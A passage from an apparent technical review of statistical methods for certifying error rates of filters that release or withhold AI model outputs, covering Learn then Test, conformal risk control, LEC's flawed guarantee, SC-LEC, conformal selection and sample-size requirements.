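The same arithmetic applies outside question answering. In *ProbeID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a program that checks whether a software tool is the one an AI agent means to call, and abstains when the evidence is unclear. Their theorem limits the probability that the program both decides and is wrong. With that limit set at 5%, the program decided 78.4% of cases in one test, so the limit among decided cases is 5/78.4, or 6.4%. The program made no wrong decisions in that test, but Chen and colleagues warn that the theorem does not guarantee an error rate observed among decisions.

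Conformal risk control cannot target the released error rate directly, because raising the cut-off can increase that rate. Suppose a filter releases ten answers and the only bad one has the highest score. The released error rate is 10%, but if the operator raises the cut-off until only that answer is left, the rate rises to 100%.

### Learn then Test

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Learn then Test*, drop the requirement that the error rate fall as the threshold rises. They turn the choice of a threshold into a series of statistical tests. Each test starts from the pessimistic hypothesis that a given cut-off has a released error rate above α, and the operator may use the cut-off only if the calibration data reject that hypothesis. For a filter, the procedure is:

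1. Before looking at any labels, fix a list of candidate cut-offs, ordered from strict to lenient.
2. At the strictest cut-off, count the calibration outputs that the filter would release (m) and the bad ones among them (x).
3. Compute the p-value, which is the probability of x or fewer errors in m outputs if the error rate were exactly α.
4. If the p-value is at most δ, certify the cut-off and move to the next one. Otherwise stop.
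5. Use the last certified cut-off. If there is none, release nothing.

The p-value is the lower tail of a binomial distribution:

p = P(Bin(m, α) ≤ x) = Σ (from i = 0 to x) C(m, i) αⁱ (1 − α)ᵐ⁻ⁱ

If the true error rate is above α, the probability of seeing so few errors is even lower than this formula gives, so the chance of wrongly certifying that one cut-off is at most δ.

The next table gives an invented scan for the question service with α = 5% and δ = 10%.

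| Cut-off | Released (m) | Bad (x) | Observed error rate | p-value | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.95 | 62 | 0 | 0% | 0.042 | certified |
| 0.90 | 101 | 1 | 1.0% | 0.036 | certified |
| 0.85 | 123 | 3 | 2.4% | 0.132 | stop |
| 0.80 | 150 | 3 | 2.0% | 0.055 | not tested |

The service uses a cut-off of 0.90. At 0.85, the observed error rate is less than half the target, but 123 outputs are too few to rule out a true rate above 5%. The cut-off of 0.80 would have passed if tested alone, but the operator may not use it, because continuing to test after a failure would give unsafe cut-offs more chances to pass by luck.

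The scan needs no correction for multiple testing, even though some tests will usually pass by accident when many are run. Every cut-off before the first one whose true released error rate exceeds α is safe by definition. The scan can therefore certify an unsafe cut-off only if that first unsafe one passes its test, which happens with probability at most δ. This bound holds however many cut-offs come later and whether or not the error rate rises steadily along the list. Kotte, who scans 200 cut-offs this way, gives the same proof and notes that the only harm from an irregular error rate is that the scan may stop early and release fewer outputs.

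The usual alternative is the Bonferroni correction, which divides δ by the number of tests. With 1,000 candidate thresholds and δ = 10%, each p-value must be at most 0.01%. A threshold with no observed errors would then need 180 released outputs to pass at α = 5%, compared with 45 in the scan. Angelopoulos and colleagues also considered a confidence bound that holds at all thresholds at once. In a simulation with 5,000 data points and a 20% target, the scan and Bonferroni both found acceptable thresholds, but the simultaneous bound found none.

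The scan's result depends on where it starts. The strictest cut-offs release too few calibration outputs to pass the test, even when all of them are good, so a scan that started there would stop at once. Angelopoulos and colleagues skipped cut-offs that released fewer than 25 images in a test with a 15% target, where 15 images without an error are enough to pass. Kotte skips cut-offs that release fewer than 20 outputs, but his version of Hoeffding's bound needs at least 38 outputs for a 20% target and 150 for a 10% target. A scan that began with 20 outputs would therefore fail whatever their labels were. Some of the failures he reports may come from the starting point rather than the scores.

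An operator can avoid this by using the scores of a separate ungraded sample to choose a starting cut-off that should release enough outputs. The operator can also start at several cut-offs, but must then divide δ among them. With five starts, each test runs at 2% and needs 77 released outputs without an error.

The error rate among outputs released at the chosen cut-off is at most α with probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration data. The proof assumes that draws are independent, not just exchangeable.

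The same procedure can enforce several limits together. To limit both the released error rate and the good-output loss rate, the operator computes a p-value for each limit and uses the larger one. A cut-off passes only if it meets both limits, and the operator does not need to divide δ between them. The operator does have to choose the scan order more carefully, because a scan that starts at a very strict cut-off would lose too many good outputs and fail at its first test.

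### Which bound to use

The binomial p-value works only if every output is either good or bad. Some tasks have partial losses, such as the share of fields that a model extracted wrongly from a document. For these, the operator computes an upper confidence bound on the average loss of released outputs and certifies the cut-off if the bound is at most α. R denotes the observed average loss of the m released outputs.

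Hoeffding's inequality gives the simplest bound:

R + √(ln(1/δ) / (2m))

The margin depends only on m and δ, so it is as wide for losses that are nearly all zero as for an even mix of zeros and ones. It is close to the best possible when the error rate is near 50%, where losses vary most, and very loose for a target like 5%. (Kotte uses ln(2/δ) in place of ln(1/δ), which makes the margin about 14% wider at δ = 10%.)

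The empirical Bernstein bound uses the sample variance v of the losses:

R + √(2v ln(2/δ) / m) + 7 ln(2/δ) / (3(m − 1))

If most losses are zero, v and the middle term are small. The last term doesn't depend on the variance and is large in small samples. Kotte derives the condition for Bernstein to give a lower bound than Hoeffding, using ln(2/δ) in both. At δ = 10%, Bernstein's bound is never lower with fewer than 35 released outputs. For good-or-bad labels, the condition requires an observed error rate below about 6% with 120 released outputs and below about 18% with 600. Bernstein is therefore better for strict targets and large samples, but Hoeffding can be better for lenient targets.

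Betting-based bounds treat the test as a game. A gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets, one released output at a time, that losses will average less than α. After an output with loss r, the wealth is multiplied by

1 + κ(α − r),

where κ is the size of the bet, chosen from earlier outputs only. If the true average loss is α or more, none of these bets is favourable, and the chance that the wealth ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. With δ = 10%, the cut-off passes if the gambler turns 1 into 10.

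Kotte caps κ at one half and bets nothing on the first output. With α = 5% and the maximum bet, each good output adds 2.5% to the wealth and each error removes almost half of it. The result depends on the order of the outputs, so he repeats the game in 22 orders fixed in advance and keeps the lowest final wealth. Betting adapts to the losses without Bernstein's extra term, an advantage that is largest in small samples. In his tests, betting certified the most settings at strict targets, followed by Bernstein and then Hoeffding.

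Without the cap, the gambler could bet κ = 1/(1 − α). Every good output would then multiply the wealth by 1/(1 − α), and the wealth would reach 10 after exactly as many good outputs as the binomial test needs, but a single error would reduce it to zero. The cap keeps the bets smaller, so the wealth needs more outputs to reach 10 but can survive some errors.

The exact binomial test is the best choice for good-or-bad labels because it uses the actual distribution of the error count. Suppose a cut-off releases 1,000 calibration outputs, with α = 5% and δ = 10%. The cut-off passes the binomial test with up to 40 errors, the Bernstein bound with up to 29 and the one-sided Hoeffding bound with up to 16. Kotte's question-answering and classification tasks have good-or-bad labels, so cut-offs that failed his reported bounds on those tasks could have passed the binomial test.

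For partial losses, Angelopoulos and colleagues recommend the Hoeffding–Bentkus bound. It uses the smaller of two p-values, one from a sharper form of Hoeffding's inequality and the other equal to a binomial tail probability multiplied by e (about 2.72). Kotte shows that this bound is never looser than plain Hoeffding. He reports the more conservative bounds as his main results because filters certified by Hoeffding–Bentkus exceeded their target slightly more often. They still did so far less often than δ allows.

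### How many graded outputs the test needs

The smallest useful sample is the one that passes with no errors at all. The binomial p-value is then (1 − α)ᵐ, so for α = 5% and δ = 10% the operator needs 0.95ᵐ ≤ 0.1:

m ≥ ln(0.1) / ln(0.95) = 44.9, so 45 released outputs.

One-sided Hoeffding requires √(ln(10) / (2m)) ≤ 0.05:

m ≥ ln(10) / (2 × 0.05²) = 460.5, so 461 released outputs.

| Bound | Released outputs needed with no errors |
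| --- | --- |
| Exact binomial | 45 |
| Betting, with Kotte's cap | 95 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 141 |
| Hoeffding, one-sided | 461 |

The gap grows as the target gets stricter, because the binomial requirement is roughly proportional to 1/α and the Hoeffding requirement to 1/α². At α = 1%, the two requirements are 230 and 11,513.

These numbers count only outputs above the cut-off, so an operator who grades a random sample of all outputs has to grade many more. If 10% of outputs clear the cut-off, finding 45 above it takes about 450 graded outputs on average, and finding Hoeffding's 461 takes about 4,600. A sample of 450 would contain fewer than 45 nearly half the time, because the number that clears the cut-off varies from sample to sample. Grading about 560 gives a 95% chance of at least 45. The operator could grade fewer outputs by sampling at random only from those above the most lenient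 cut-off on the list.

With a sample of 45, a single error also fails the test. If the true released error rate at a cut-off is 2%, the chance of seeing no errors in 45 outputs is only 40%, so the test would usually reject a cut-off that comfortably meets the 5% target. With 260 released outputs, the test allows eight errors, and the same cut-off passes 92% of the time. If the cut-off releases 10% of outputs, getting 260 released outputs requires grading about 2,600. When the bad rate is high, fewer outputs clear any cut-off strict enough to meet the target, so even more must be graded.

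### Methods with two thresholds

Some systems return several candidate answers instead of one. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (Xu, Guo and Wei, 2026) uses one threshold to decide which cases to answer and another to decide how many candidate labels to include. The user sets a minimum share of cases to answer and a maximum expected loss among the answered cases. For example, the loss might be 1 if the set of labels misses the true one.

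The second threshold makes conformal risk control usable again. Once the choice of cases is fixed, adding labels to a set can only lower the loss, so the error rate among answered cases can only fall as the threshold admits more labels. But selecting cases can break exchangeability. If the operator fits the first threshold on calibration data alone, the new case is treated differently from the calibration cases. Xu and colleagues therefore compute that threshold from the calibration cases and the new case together, which treats them all alike but requires repeating the calculation for every new case. They also offer a faster version that reuses the thresholds and gives a high-probability guarantee.

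The version with repeated calculation needs only 19 answered calibration cases for a 5% target, compared with 45 for the binomial test, because its guarantee holds on average. The guarantee also applies to sets of labels rather than single answers. A set of five labels counts as correct if one of them is right, so when a model is usually wrong, the method may meet its target by returning long lists. That could help a doctor comparing diagnoses, but not a service that has to show one answer.

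In *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control*, Yu and Liu (2026) also tune one threshold for the prediction and another for abstention. With probability 1 − δ, their procedure simultaneously bounds the released error rate from above, the release rate from below, and a utility that adds the value of each released output and subtracts a fixed penalty for each withheld one. The lower bound on the release rate rules out a filter that meets its error target by releasing almost nothing. If no pair of thresholds meets the limits, the procedure reports the task as infeasible.

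To bound the released error rate, Yu and Liu give each calibration output the value

Z = A(L − α),

where A is 1 if the filter releases the output and 0 otherwise, and L is its loss. The average of Z is at most zero exactly when the released error rate is at most α, so a bound on an ordinary average replaces a bound on a ratio. Withheld outputs have Z = 0. When the filter releases little, Z therefore varies little, and the empirical Bernstein bound takes advantage of that. Hoeffding's bound applied to all outputs does not, and its margin for the released error rate grows in proportion to 1/(release rate). With Bernstein, the main part of the margin grows only with the square root of that factor, so at a release rate of 10% it is about 3.2 times as wide as at full release, not 10 times.

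That advantage is over a weak competitor. The scan in Learn then Test uses only released outputs, and its margin already grows with the square root, even with Hoeffding's bound. In Yu and Liu's own experiments, their method certified release rates up to 22 percentage points higher than a Hoeffding-based method on one image-labelling dataset, but the Hoeffding-based method did better on another, where each image counted as either right or wrong. For a filter with one threshold and good-or-bad labels, the binomial scan is simpler, and Yu and Liu's method is useful mainly when the operator also needs a guaranteed release rate or utility.

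## Guarantees that hold on average, for single outputs and for batches

Learn then Test protects the operator against an unlucky calibration set. At a 5% target with δ = 10%, this requires at least 45 released outputs without an error. Some operators need only a released error rate that stays at or below α on average over calibration sets. Conformal risk control gives an average guarantee for the joint error rate with little data. However, it requires a loss that never increases as the cut-off rises, and the released error rate can increase. Several recent papers try to overcome this limitation for single outputs. For outputs that arrive in batches, another option is a standard method for running many statistical tests.

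### Turning the ratio into an average

Let "error" be 1 for a bad output and 0 for a good one, and let "released" be 1 or 0 in the same way. The target for the pooled released error rate is then

E[error × released] / E[released] ≤ α.

Multiplying both sides by the denominator and moving everything to the left gives the condition that *LEC* uses:

E[(error − α) × released] ≤ 0.

This is the same average that Yu and Liu bound, and the condition is equivalent to the target as long as the filter releases something. The quantity inside the expectation is a linear loss. A withheld output contributes 0, a good released output −α and a bad released output 1 − α. At α = 5%, one bad released output adds 0.95, and 19 good ones at −0.05 each cancel it.

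In the question service with 800 bad answers in 1,000, the filter releases 40 bad answers and 180 good ones. The total loss is 40 × 0.95 − 180 × 0.05 = 29, or 0.029 per answer. The identity

released error rate = α + (average linear loss) / (release rate)

turns this back into 5% + 0.029/0.22 = 18.2%, as before.

The calibration rule in *LEC* goes down the list of calibration outputs from the highest score and keeps a running total of the linear loss. The cut-off is the lowest score at which the total is −1 or less. If there is no such score, the filter withholds everything. With x bad outputs among the top k, the requirement is x − αk ≤ −1, which is the same as

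(x + 1) / k ≤ α.

At α = 5%, 20 released outputs with no errors are enough to satisfy the rule. With 1,000 released outputs, the rule allows up to 49 errors, while the binomial test at δ = 10% allows up to 40.

The extra room lets the filter release more answers. The paper compared the rule with exact binomial confidence bounds on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, over 500 random splits of the data. With a 5% target and the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the rule released 71.9% of the good answers, while the binomial bound released 62.4%. Average error rates stayed below their targets, though sometimes only just, as with the 4.97% for one model on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice set. But these conditions were fairly easy. At a 25% target, the filters for all eight models on TriviaQA released every good answer, so the share of bad answers before filtering was probably not much above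 25%.

### Why the most lenient cut-off can miss the target

Lowering the cut-off past a good answer reduces the running total by α, and lowering it past a bad one raises the total by 1 − α, so the total can cross −1 several times on the way down the list. The rule takes the last crossing. Sometimes the total is low there only because the calibration set happens to contain fewer bad answers than we should expect among new answers.

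Wang and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the original method, constructed a case in which this breaks the guarantee. Scores are spread evenly, and whether an answer is good depends only on its place in the ranking:

| Place in the ranking | Answers in this band | Released error rate if the filter releases this band and all above it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Top 10% | all good | 0% |
| Next 10% | all bad | 50% |
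| Next 40% | all good | 16.7% |
| Bottom 40% | all bad | 50% |

With a target of 20% bad answers among those released, a filter is safe if it releases at most 12.5% of answers, or between 50% and 62.5%. The operator has 25 graded answers, drawn independently. Wang and colleagues summed over all 3,276 ways to divide 25 answers among the four bands, using exact arithmetic. The rule releases 25.97% of new answers on average, and 20.80% of the released answers are bad. A simulation with 500,000 calibration sets gave a range of 20.5% to 21.1% for that share.

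Two calibration sets show how the excess arises. In the first, the bands contain 3, 1, 12 and 9 of the graded answers, from top to bottom. This set is lucky, because the second band should hold two or three. Only one of the top 16 answers is bad. The 17th is also bad, but the rule can still include it because (2 + 1)/17 is below 20%. The cut-off then falls inside the bottom band and releases 64% of answers on average, of which about 22% are bad. In the second set, the counts are 2, 3, 10 and 10. Three of the top 15 answers are bad, (3 + 1)/15 is above 20%, and no other cut-off qualifies, so the filter withholds everything. It therefore releases no good answers to offset the extra errors from lucky sets. The rule withholds everything for 54% of calibration sets.

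The excess is only 0.8 percentage points and the example is artificial, but the example satisfies every assumption of the published theorem, so the proof must contain a mistake. Wang and colleagues locate it in the step that replaces the new output's expected loss with the average loss of all n + 1 outputs at the fitted cut-off. If that step were valid, the rest would follow, since the calibration outputs total at most −1 and the new output adds less than 1. Exchangeability justifies the step only if swapping the new output with a calibration output would leave the cut-off unchanged. The swap would generally change the cut-off, because the operator fits it on the calibration outputs alone.

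Conformal risk control has the same asymmetry, but its cut-off errs on the strict side. A stricter cut-off cannot increase the loss used there, but it can increase the linear loss. The proof also does not account for calibration sets for which no cut-off qualifies, and whose total is therefore 0 rather than −1.

*LEC* extends the rule to pairs of models, where a second model answers the questions on which the first model's score is too low. At a 5% target on CommonsenseQA, a 3-billion-parameter model alone answered 20.3% of the questions, and adding an 8-billion-parameter model raised this to 33.9%. The proof for pairs uses the same faulty step, so this version also lacks a valid guarantee.

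Wang and colleagues tested the original rule on real data in 60 combinations of dataset, model and target, and its error rate also exceeded the target in 21 of them. Thirteen of the 21 were on TriviaQA, the dataset with the highest bad rates, where the models got 39% to 55% of questions wrong under an exact-match test. With a 5% target on TriviaQA, the rule released 2.6% to 14.5% of answers across the four models, and 5.2% to 7.3% of the released answers were bad. These rates come from a fixed pool of questions and include some sampling noise, so unlike the exact calculation, they do not prove a violation.

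### Measuring how much the cut-off moves

Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, replaces the missing step with a measure of stability. He considers a cut-off fitted on all n + 1 outputs, including the new one. Because that cut-off treats every output alike, the new output's expected loss equals the expected average loss, which the fitting procedure controls. He then leaves out each output in turn, refits the cut-off on the other n and records the omitted output's loss. The slack β is an upper limit on how much this raises the average loss. If the cut-off fitted on all n + 1 outputs has an expected loss of at most α − β, the cut-off used in practice, fitted on n, has an expected loss of at most α. For a loss that can only fall as the cut-off rises, β is zero and the result is ordinary conformal risk control.

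The counterexample fits this account. With all 26 answers, the average linear loss is −0.0227. Leaving out the new answer adds 0.0248, which makes the loss positive, at 0.0021, and breaks the target.

For a filter with one cut-off, Angelopoulos shows that β is at most

2 × max(α, 1 − α) × E[K] / (n + 1),

where K is the largest number of places that the cut-off moves in the ranking when one calibration output drops out. Removing a bad output lowers the running total by 1 − α, so the cut-off can move down until new errors have used up that room. Suppose α = 5% and a quarter of the answers just below the cut-off are bad. Each further answer then adds 0.2 to the total on average, and the 0.95 from one removed error lasts for about five places. With 1,000 calibration outputs and an average K of five, the bound on β is 0.0095.

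K is small when the error rate rises steeply below the cut-off, and large when the running error rate stays close to α over a long stretch of the ranking. A score that does not separate good outputs from bad ones well near the cut-off therefore makes the filter less stable, even if its overall ranking is good.

The bound is loose, so in his experiments Angelopoulos estimates β directly. He resamples the calibration outputs with replacement and measures the effect of leaving points out of each resampled dataset. On ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, he estimated β at 0.006, using 1,000 calibration images and a target of 90% accuracy among released labels. Accuracy was just under 90% with the uncorrected rule and slightly above 90% with the corrected one. Learn then Test was stricter, and its results varied more between samples. Angelopoulos has no finite-sample guarantee for the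 estimate of β, so a filter that relies on it has no strict guarantee either.

### Slack and the release rate

A slack of 0.006 sounds negligible, but it applies to the linear loss and not to the released error rate. If the expected linear loss is at most β, the identity above gives

released error rate ≤ α + β / (release rate).

A slack of 0.006 weakens the guarantee by 0.75 percentage points for a filter that releases 80% of outputs, and by 6 points for one that releases 10%, which turns a 5% target into an 11% guarantee. The operator could compensate by aiming for a linear loss of −β (here −0.006), but at α = 5%, a filter that releases 10% of outputs cannot get below −0.005, even if every released output is good.

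Angelopoulos's corollary for selective classification states that accuracy among released outputs is at least 1 − α − β, without dividing by the release rate. Wang and colleagues point out that the bound on the linear loss does not by itself imply this. The division changes little when a filter releases most outputs, but it matters more when most outputs are bad, because the filter then usually has to release few of them.

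### Requiring every stricter cut-off to pass

*Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* takes a simpler approach, accepting a cut-off only if the average linear loss on the calibration set, plus a correction of (1 − α)/(n + 1), is at most zero at that cut-off and at every stricter one on the list. This excludes isolated low points such as the second safe region in the counterexample. With enough data, the filter in that example would settle at releasing 12.5% of outputs, although it could safely release up to 62.5%.

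The list of cut-offs needs to start at one that releases enough calibration outputs to be able to pass. A cut-off that releases nothing has a loss of zero but fails once the operator adds the correction. At α = 5%, any cut-off that releases fewer than 19 calibration outputs fails, even if none of those outputs is bad. If the list included such cut-offs, no lower cut-off could qualify.

The guarantee is asymptotic, meaning it holds in the limit as the calibration set grows but may not hold for a set of 500 or 5,000 outputs. In tests with a 15% target error rate, the filter released 46.2% of answers on a conversational question set, with an average error rate of 14.3%, and 58.7% on a medical multiple-choice set, with an average of 13.8%. These shares were 6.1 and 7.4 percentage points higher than those of a filter based on Hoeffding's inequality, which is a weak baseline for good-or-bad labels.

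### A safe anchor with limited expansion

Wang and colleagues' method, SC-LEC, keeps a finite-sample guarantee by limiting its search for a cut-off. It starts from an anchor, a cut-off that earlier data have shown to be safe, and may lower the cut-off by at most h places in the ranking of a fresh calibration set. Within that window, it uses the most lenient cut-off whose running total is at most zero.

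The anchor's reserve pays for errors in the window. The reserve is

η = (release rate at the anchor) × (α − error rate at the anchor),

which is the amount by which the anchor's expected linear loss lies below zero. By exchangeability, a new output falls within the first h places below the anchor with probability at most h/(n + 1), and each such output costs at most 1 − α. This gives

expected linear loss ≤ −η(1 − q) + (1 − α)h / (n + 1).

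Here q limits the chance that the anchor itself looks unsafe on the fresh calibration set, in which case the filter might withhold everything and the reserve would be lost. It is

q = exp(−n × [α ln(α/(α − η)) + (1 − α) ln((1 − α)/(1 − α + η))]).

The operator chooses the largest h for which the bound on the loss is not positive.

Consider an anchor that releases 10% of outputs with an error rate of 1%, and a target of 5%. The reserve is 0.1 × 0.04 = 0.004. The calculation for two sizes of calibration set is:

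| Calibration outputs | q | Largest h before rounding | Places allowed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 0.837 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 0.170 | 34.97 | 34 |

With 1,000 calibration outputs, the filter cannot move from the anchor. With 10,000, it can move 34 places, which raises the release rate from 10% to about 10.3%. The movement is so limited partly because the formula for q uses only the size of the reserve. An anchor that releases about 100 of the 1,000 calibration outputs, with one expected error, would need about six errors to look unsafe, and the chance of that is below 0.1%. But even with q = 0, the filter could move only four places.

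These figures assume that the operator already knows the reserve. SC-LEC estimates it from a separate certification set by bounding the average linear loss over all outputs, including withheld ones. For this anchor, with δ = 5%, establishing a positive reserve this way takes about 17,300 graded outputs with no other candidates, or about 34,700 with 20 candidate anchors. An operator using the binomial test could approve the same cut-off for use with about 930 graded outputs, if 93 clear it and one of those is bad. Bounding the release rate and the error rate separately would also need fewer graded outputs than SC-LEC. With 3,000 graded outputs, 300 of them released and three of those bad, exact binomial limits would put the reserve at 0.0019 or more.

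### Results on question answering

Wang and colleagues tested SC-LEC with four Qwen models of 7 to 32 billion parameters on CommonsenseQA, TriviaQA and ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. They randomly split each dataset 100 times into parts for proposing anchors, certifying them, fitting the final cut-off and testing. The next table gives their results on TriviaQA at a target of 20%, with models ordered by bad rate. Each cell shows the release rate followed by the released error rate.

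| Model | Bad rate | LEC | SC-LEC | Learn then Test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54.7% | 34.7% / 19.9% | 0.4% / 12.2% | 25.6% / 14.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 53.7% | 37.0% / 20.2% | 5.8% / 10.5% | 28.6% / 14.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 50.0% | 39.2% / 19.9% | 23.3% / 9.1% | 32.8% / 14.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 39.0% | 63.8% / 20.2% | 39.0% / 10.4% | 55.9% / 16.1% |

For the model with the highest bad rate, SC-LEC certified an anchor in only 2 of the 100 splits and withheld every output in the other 98. At a 5% target, it released no outputs for any of the four models, and Learn then Test released almost none.

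The method did better where the bad rate was low. On CommonsenseQA at a 20% target, Qwen2.5-32B's anchor released 67.3% of answers and the expansion raised this to 77.5%, with an error rate of 7.8%. But this model was wrong on only 16% of questions, so it could have met the target without a filter. The added answers had an error rate of 23.4%, which is above the target, but the anchor's error rate was low enough to keep the overall rate below it. A guarantee on the average over all released answers allows this, although the least certain released answers are then much less reliable than the target suggests.

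Much of SC-LEC's caution comes from the choice of anchor, which in the main version is the one with the largest certified reserve. When Wang and colleagues picked the most lenient certified anchor instead, the release rate on TriviaQA rose from 39.0% to 53.2% for Qwen2.5-32B, still below the rate for Learn then Test. For Qwen2.5-7B, the release rate stayed at 0.4%.

Learn then Test released more outputs than the main version of SC-LEC in 51 of the 60 combinations and fewer in 6. Both released nothing in the other three. Learn then Test did this with fewer graded answers (2,490 on TriviaQA, compared with 5,976) and despite a Bonferroni correction for testing 20 cut-offs. Its guarantee also covers the particular cut-off in use, while SC-LEC's guarantee holds on average over final calibration sets. An average guarantee is easier to meet in theory, but SC-LEC has to be stricter because its proof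 allows for worst cases that seldom occur. Wang and colleagues say their experiments show no practical advantage over Learn then Test. An operator with one fixed cut-off and good-or-bad labels currently has little reason to prefer SC-LEC.

### Selecting outputs from a batch

Some services can decide about outputs in batches. A hospital might generate 1,000 draft reports overnight and decide in the morning which ones need no close check. *Conformal Alignment* (Gui, Jin and Ren, 2024) addresses this kind of problem by applying a method called conformal selection to the outputs of large pretrained models.

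The operator has n graded calibration outputs and a batch of m ungraded ones. Each output in the batch gets a conformal p-value:

p = (1 + number of bad calibration outputs that score at least as high) / (n + 1).

A small p-value means that few bad calibration outputs score as well as the new output. The p-value's denominator counts all the calibration outputs, good and bad, so the probability that a new output is bad and has a p-value of at most t is at most t. Releasing every output with p ≤ α would be the same rule as conformal risk control for the joint error rate.

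To control errors among the released outputs, the operator applies the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard way to choose among many test results:

1. Sort the m p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Find the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most αk/m.
3. Release the k outputs with the smallest p-values, or none if no k qualifies.

The limit αk/m is the target α multiplied by k/m, the share of the batch released, and this product is the matching joint target. The procedure finds a cut-off at which the two agree.

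It is easier to see this from the scores. Let B be the number of bad calibration outputs at or above a cut-off and R the number of batch outputs there. Apart from ties, the procedure picks the most lenient cut-off at which

(m / (n + 1)) × (B + 1) / R ≤ α.

The left side estimates the released error rate by scaling the bad calibration count to the size of the batch. In the question service example, 800 of the 1,000 graded answers are bad, the batch has 1,000 answers, and α = 5%. With the bell-curve scores assumed earlier, when 6 bad calibration answers score above the cut-off, about 144 batch answers do too, and the estimate is 4.9%. Lowering the cut-off to include a seventh bad calibration answer raises the batch count to about 149 and the estimate to 5.4%, which is above α, so the service would release the 144.

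The false discovery rate is the expected share of bad outputs among those released from a batch, where the share counts as zero if nothing is released. This rate is guaranteed to be at most α if the calibration outputs and the batch are exchangeable and the operator trained the scorer on other data.

This rule also takes the most lenient cut-off that looks acceptable, yet it keeps its guarantee. To see why, suppose the cut-off starts low enough to include everything and rises step by step. Each bad output it passes is equally likely to be any of the bad ones that were still above it, from the calibration set or from the batch. The ratio of remaining bad batch outputs to B + 1 therefore does not rise on average, wherever the procedure stops. At the start, this ratio averages at most m/(n + 1). The share of bad outputs among those released is the ratio times (B + 1)/R, and the stopping rule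 keeps (B + 1)/R at or below α(n + 1)/m, so the expected share is at most α. Good calibration outputs count only towards n, so a lucky run of them cannot loosen the cut-off the way it can with the running total in *LEC*.

Because the procedure uses the whole batch, the decision about one output depends on the others. The service might release an answer in one batch and withhold an answer with the same score in the next. This inconsistency is acceptable for overnight reports but awkward for a live chatbot.

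### The smallest batch share that can pass

No p-value can be smaller than 1/(n + 1). With 500 calibration outputs, the minimum is 1/501. To release k outputs, the procedure needs 1/501 ≤ 0.05 × k/m, so

k/m ≥ 1 / (501 × 0.05) = 3.99%.

In a batch of 1,000, the filter releases either no outputs or at least 40. If it releases exactly 40, all of them must score above every bad calibration output. If only 3% of the batch is good, the filter will almost always release nothing, even if the scorer ranks every good output above every bad one. The 30 good outputs all get the smallest possible p-value, but only about two bad outputs are likely to score above every bad calibration output and get it too, which leaves the total short of 40.

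More calibration data lower the minimum. To release a share r of the batch, the operator needs n ≥ 1/(αr) − 1 graded outputs. At α = 5%, that is 199 for a share of 10%, 499 for 4% and 1,999 for 1%. The binomial test at δ = 10% needs about 450 for a share of 10% and 4,500 for 1%. The batch method needs fewer because it gives only an average guarantee. The figures for both methods are minimums that leave no room for a bad calibration output above the cut-off.

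### Graded losses

A draft report may be partly wrong, and the operator may want to limit the average share of wrong statements in released reports. *SCoRE* (2026) addresses selection with graded losses of this kind. Such a guarantee can use e-values, which are non-negative numbers that give stronger evidence as they get larger. Here, an output's e-value must satisfy

E[loss × e-value] ≤ 1.

With a cut-off fixed in advance, a simple choice is 0 for outputs below the cut-off and

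(n + 1) / (1 + total loss of the calibration outputs above the cut-off)

for the others. The 1 in the denominator stands for the highest loss that the new output could have. Putting its actual loss there could only make the e-value larger. The product of loss and e-value would then be n + 1 times the new output's share of the total loss, and by exchangeability this averages at most 1.

The operator releases the k outputs with the largest e-values, where k is the largest number for which all k are at least m/(αk). For each released output, 1/k is then at most α/m times its e-value. Adding up the losses of the released outputs and dividing by k therefore gives an expected average loss of at most α. With the simple e-value above, the filter releases everything over the cut-off if

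(m / (n + 1)) × (1 + total calibration loss above the cut-off) / R ≤ α,

and nothing otherwise. This is the same estimate as for good-or-bad labels, with the number of bad outputs replaced by their total loss. Suppose the operator has 500 graded reports, the ones above the cut-off have a total loss of 1.2, and 120 reports in a batch of 1,000 clear the cut-off. The estimate is 3.7%, so a 5% target allows the release.

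### Empty selections

The false discovery rate counts an empty batch as a success. Suppose a service processes ten batches and withholds everything in nine of them. From the tenth it releases 20 outputs, of which 10 are bad. The average share of bad outputs is 50% divided by ten, or 5%, although half of the outputs that reach users are bad. In general, a false discovery rate of at most α allows an average error share of

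α / (probability that the batch releases something)

among batches that release anything. At a high bad rate, many batches may fall below the minimum share and release nothing, and then this limit can be far above α.

In the extreme case, a batch contains one output, and the procedure releases it if p ≤ α. The false discovery rate is then the probability that the output is bad and released, which is the joint error rate. In the question service with α = 5%, about 21% of the answers released from batches of one would be bad, compared with close to 5% for batches of 1,000 with the same p-values. In large batches with many released outputs, empty selections are rare and the share of released outputs that are bad varies little, so the false discovery rate and the released error rate are nearly equal.

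The false discovery rate and the pooled error rate can also differ when no batch is empty. Wang and colleagues note that the first is the average of a fraction and the second is a ratio of two averages. In the earlier example of two services with error shares of 5% and 60%, the pooled rate was 10%, but the average of the two shares is 32.5% because it counts the smaller service as much as the larger one. An operator who reports a false discovery rate should therefore also report the number of empty batches and the pooled error rate of everything released.

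## How much a filter must withhold when most outputs are bad

A strict enough cut-off can often bring the released error rate down to the target, but the filter may then release very little. When the bad rate π is above the target α, any filter must withhold at least a certain share of outputs, whatever score it uses, and we can find that minimum by counting.

### The withholding floor

Let w be the share of all outputs that the filter withholds, so that it releases 1 − w. If the filter meets its target, the bad outputs it releases make up at most α(1 − w) of all outputs. The bad outputs it withholds make up at most w, even if it withholds nothing else. These two groups contain all the bad outputs, so

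π ≤ α(1 − w) + w,

and solving for w gives the withholding floor:

w ≥ (π − α) / (1 − α).

For π = 80% and α = 5%, the floor is 0.75/0.95, or 78.9%. In the question service with 1,000 answers, the filter must withhold at least 790 and can release at most 210. A perfect score, which puts all 200 good answers above all 800 bad ones, reaches this limit by releasing the 200 good answers and 10 bad ones. Then 4.8% of the released answers are bad, and an eleventh bad answer would raise this to 5.2%. The target allows the 10 bad answers but doesn't require them, so an operator can withhold all 800 bad answers instead.

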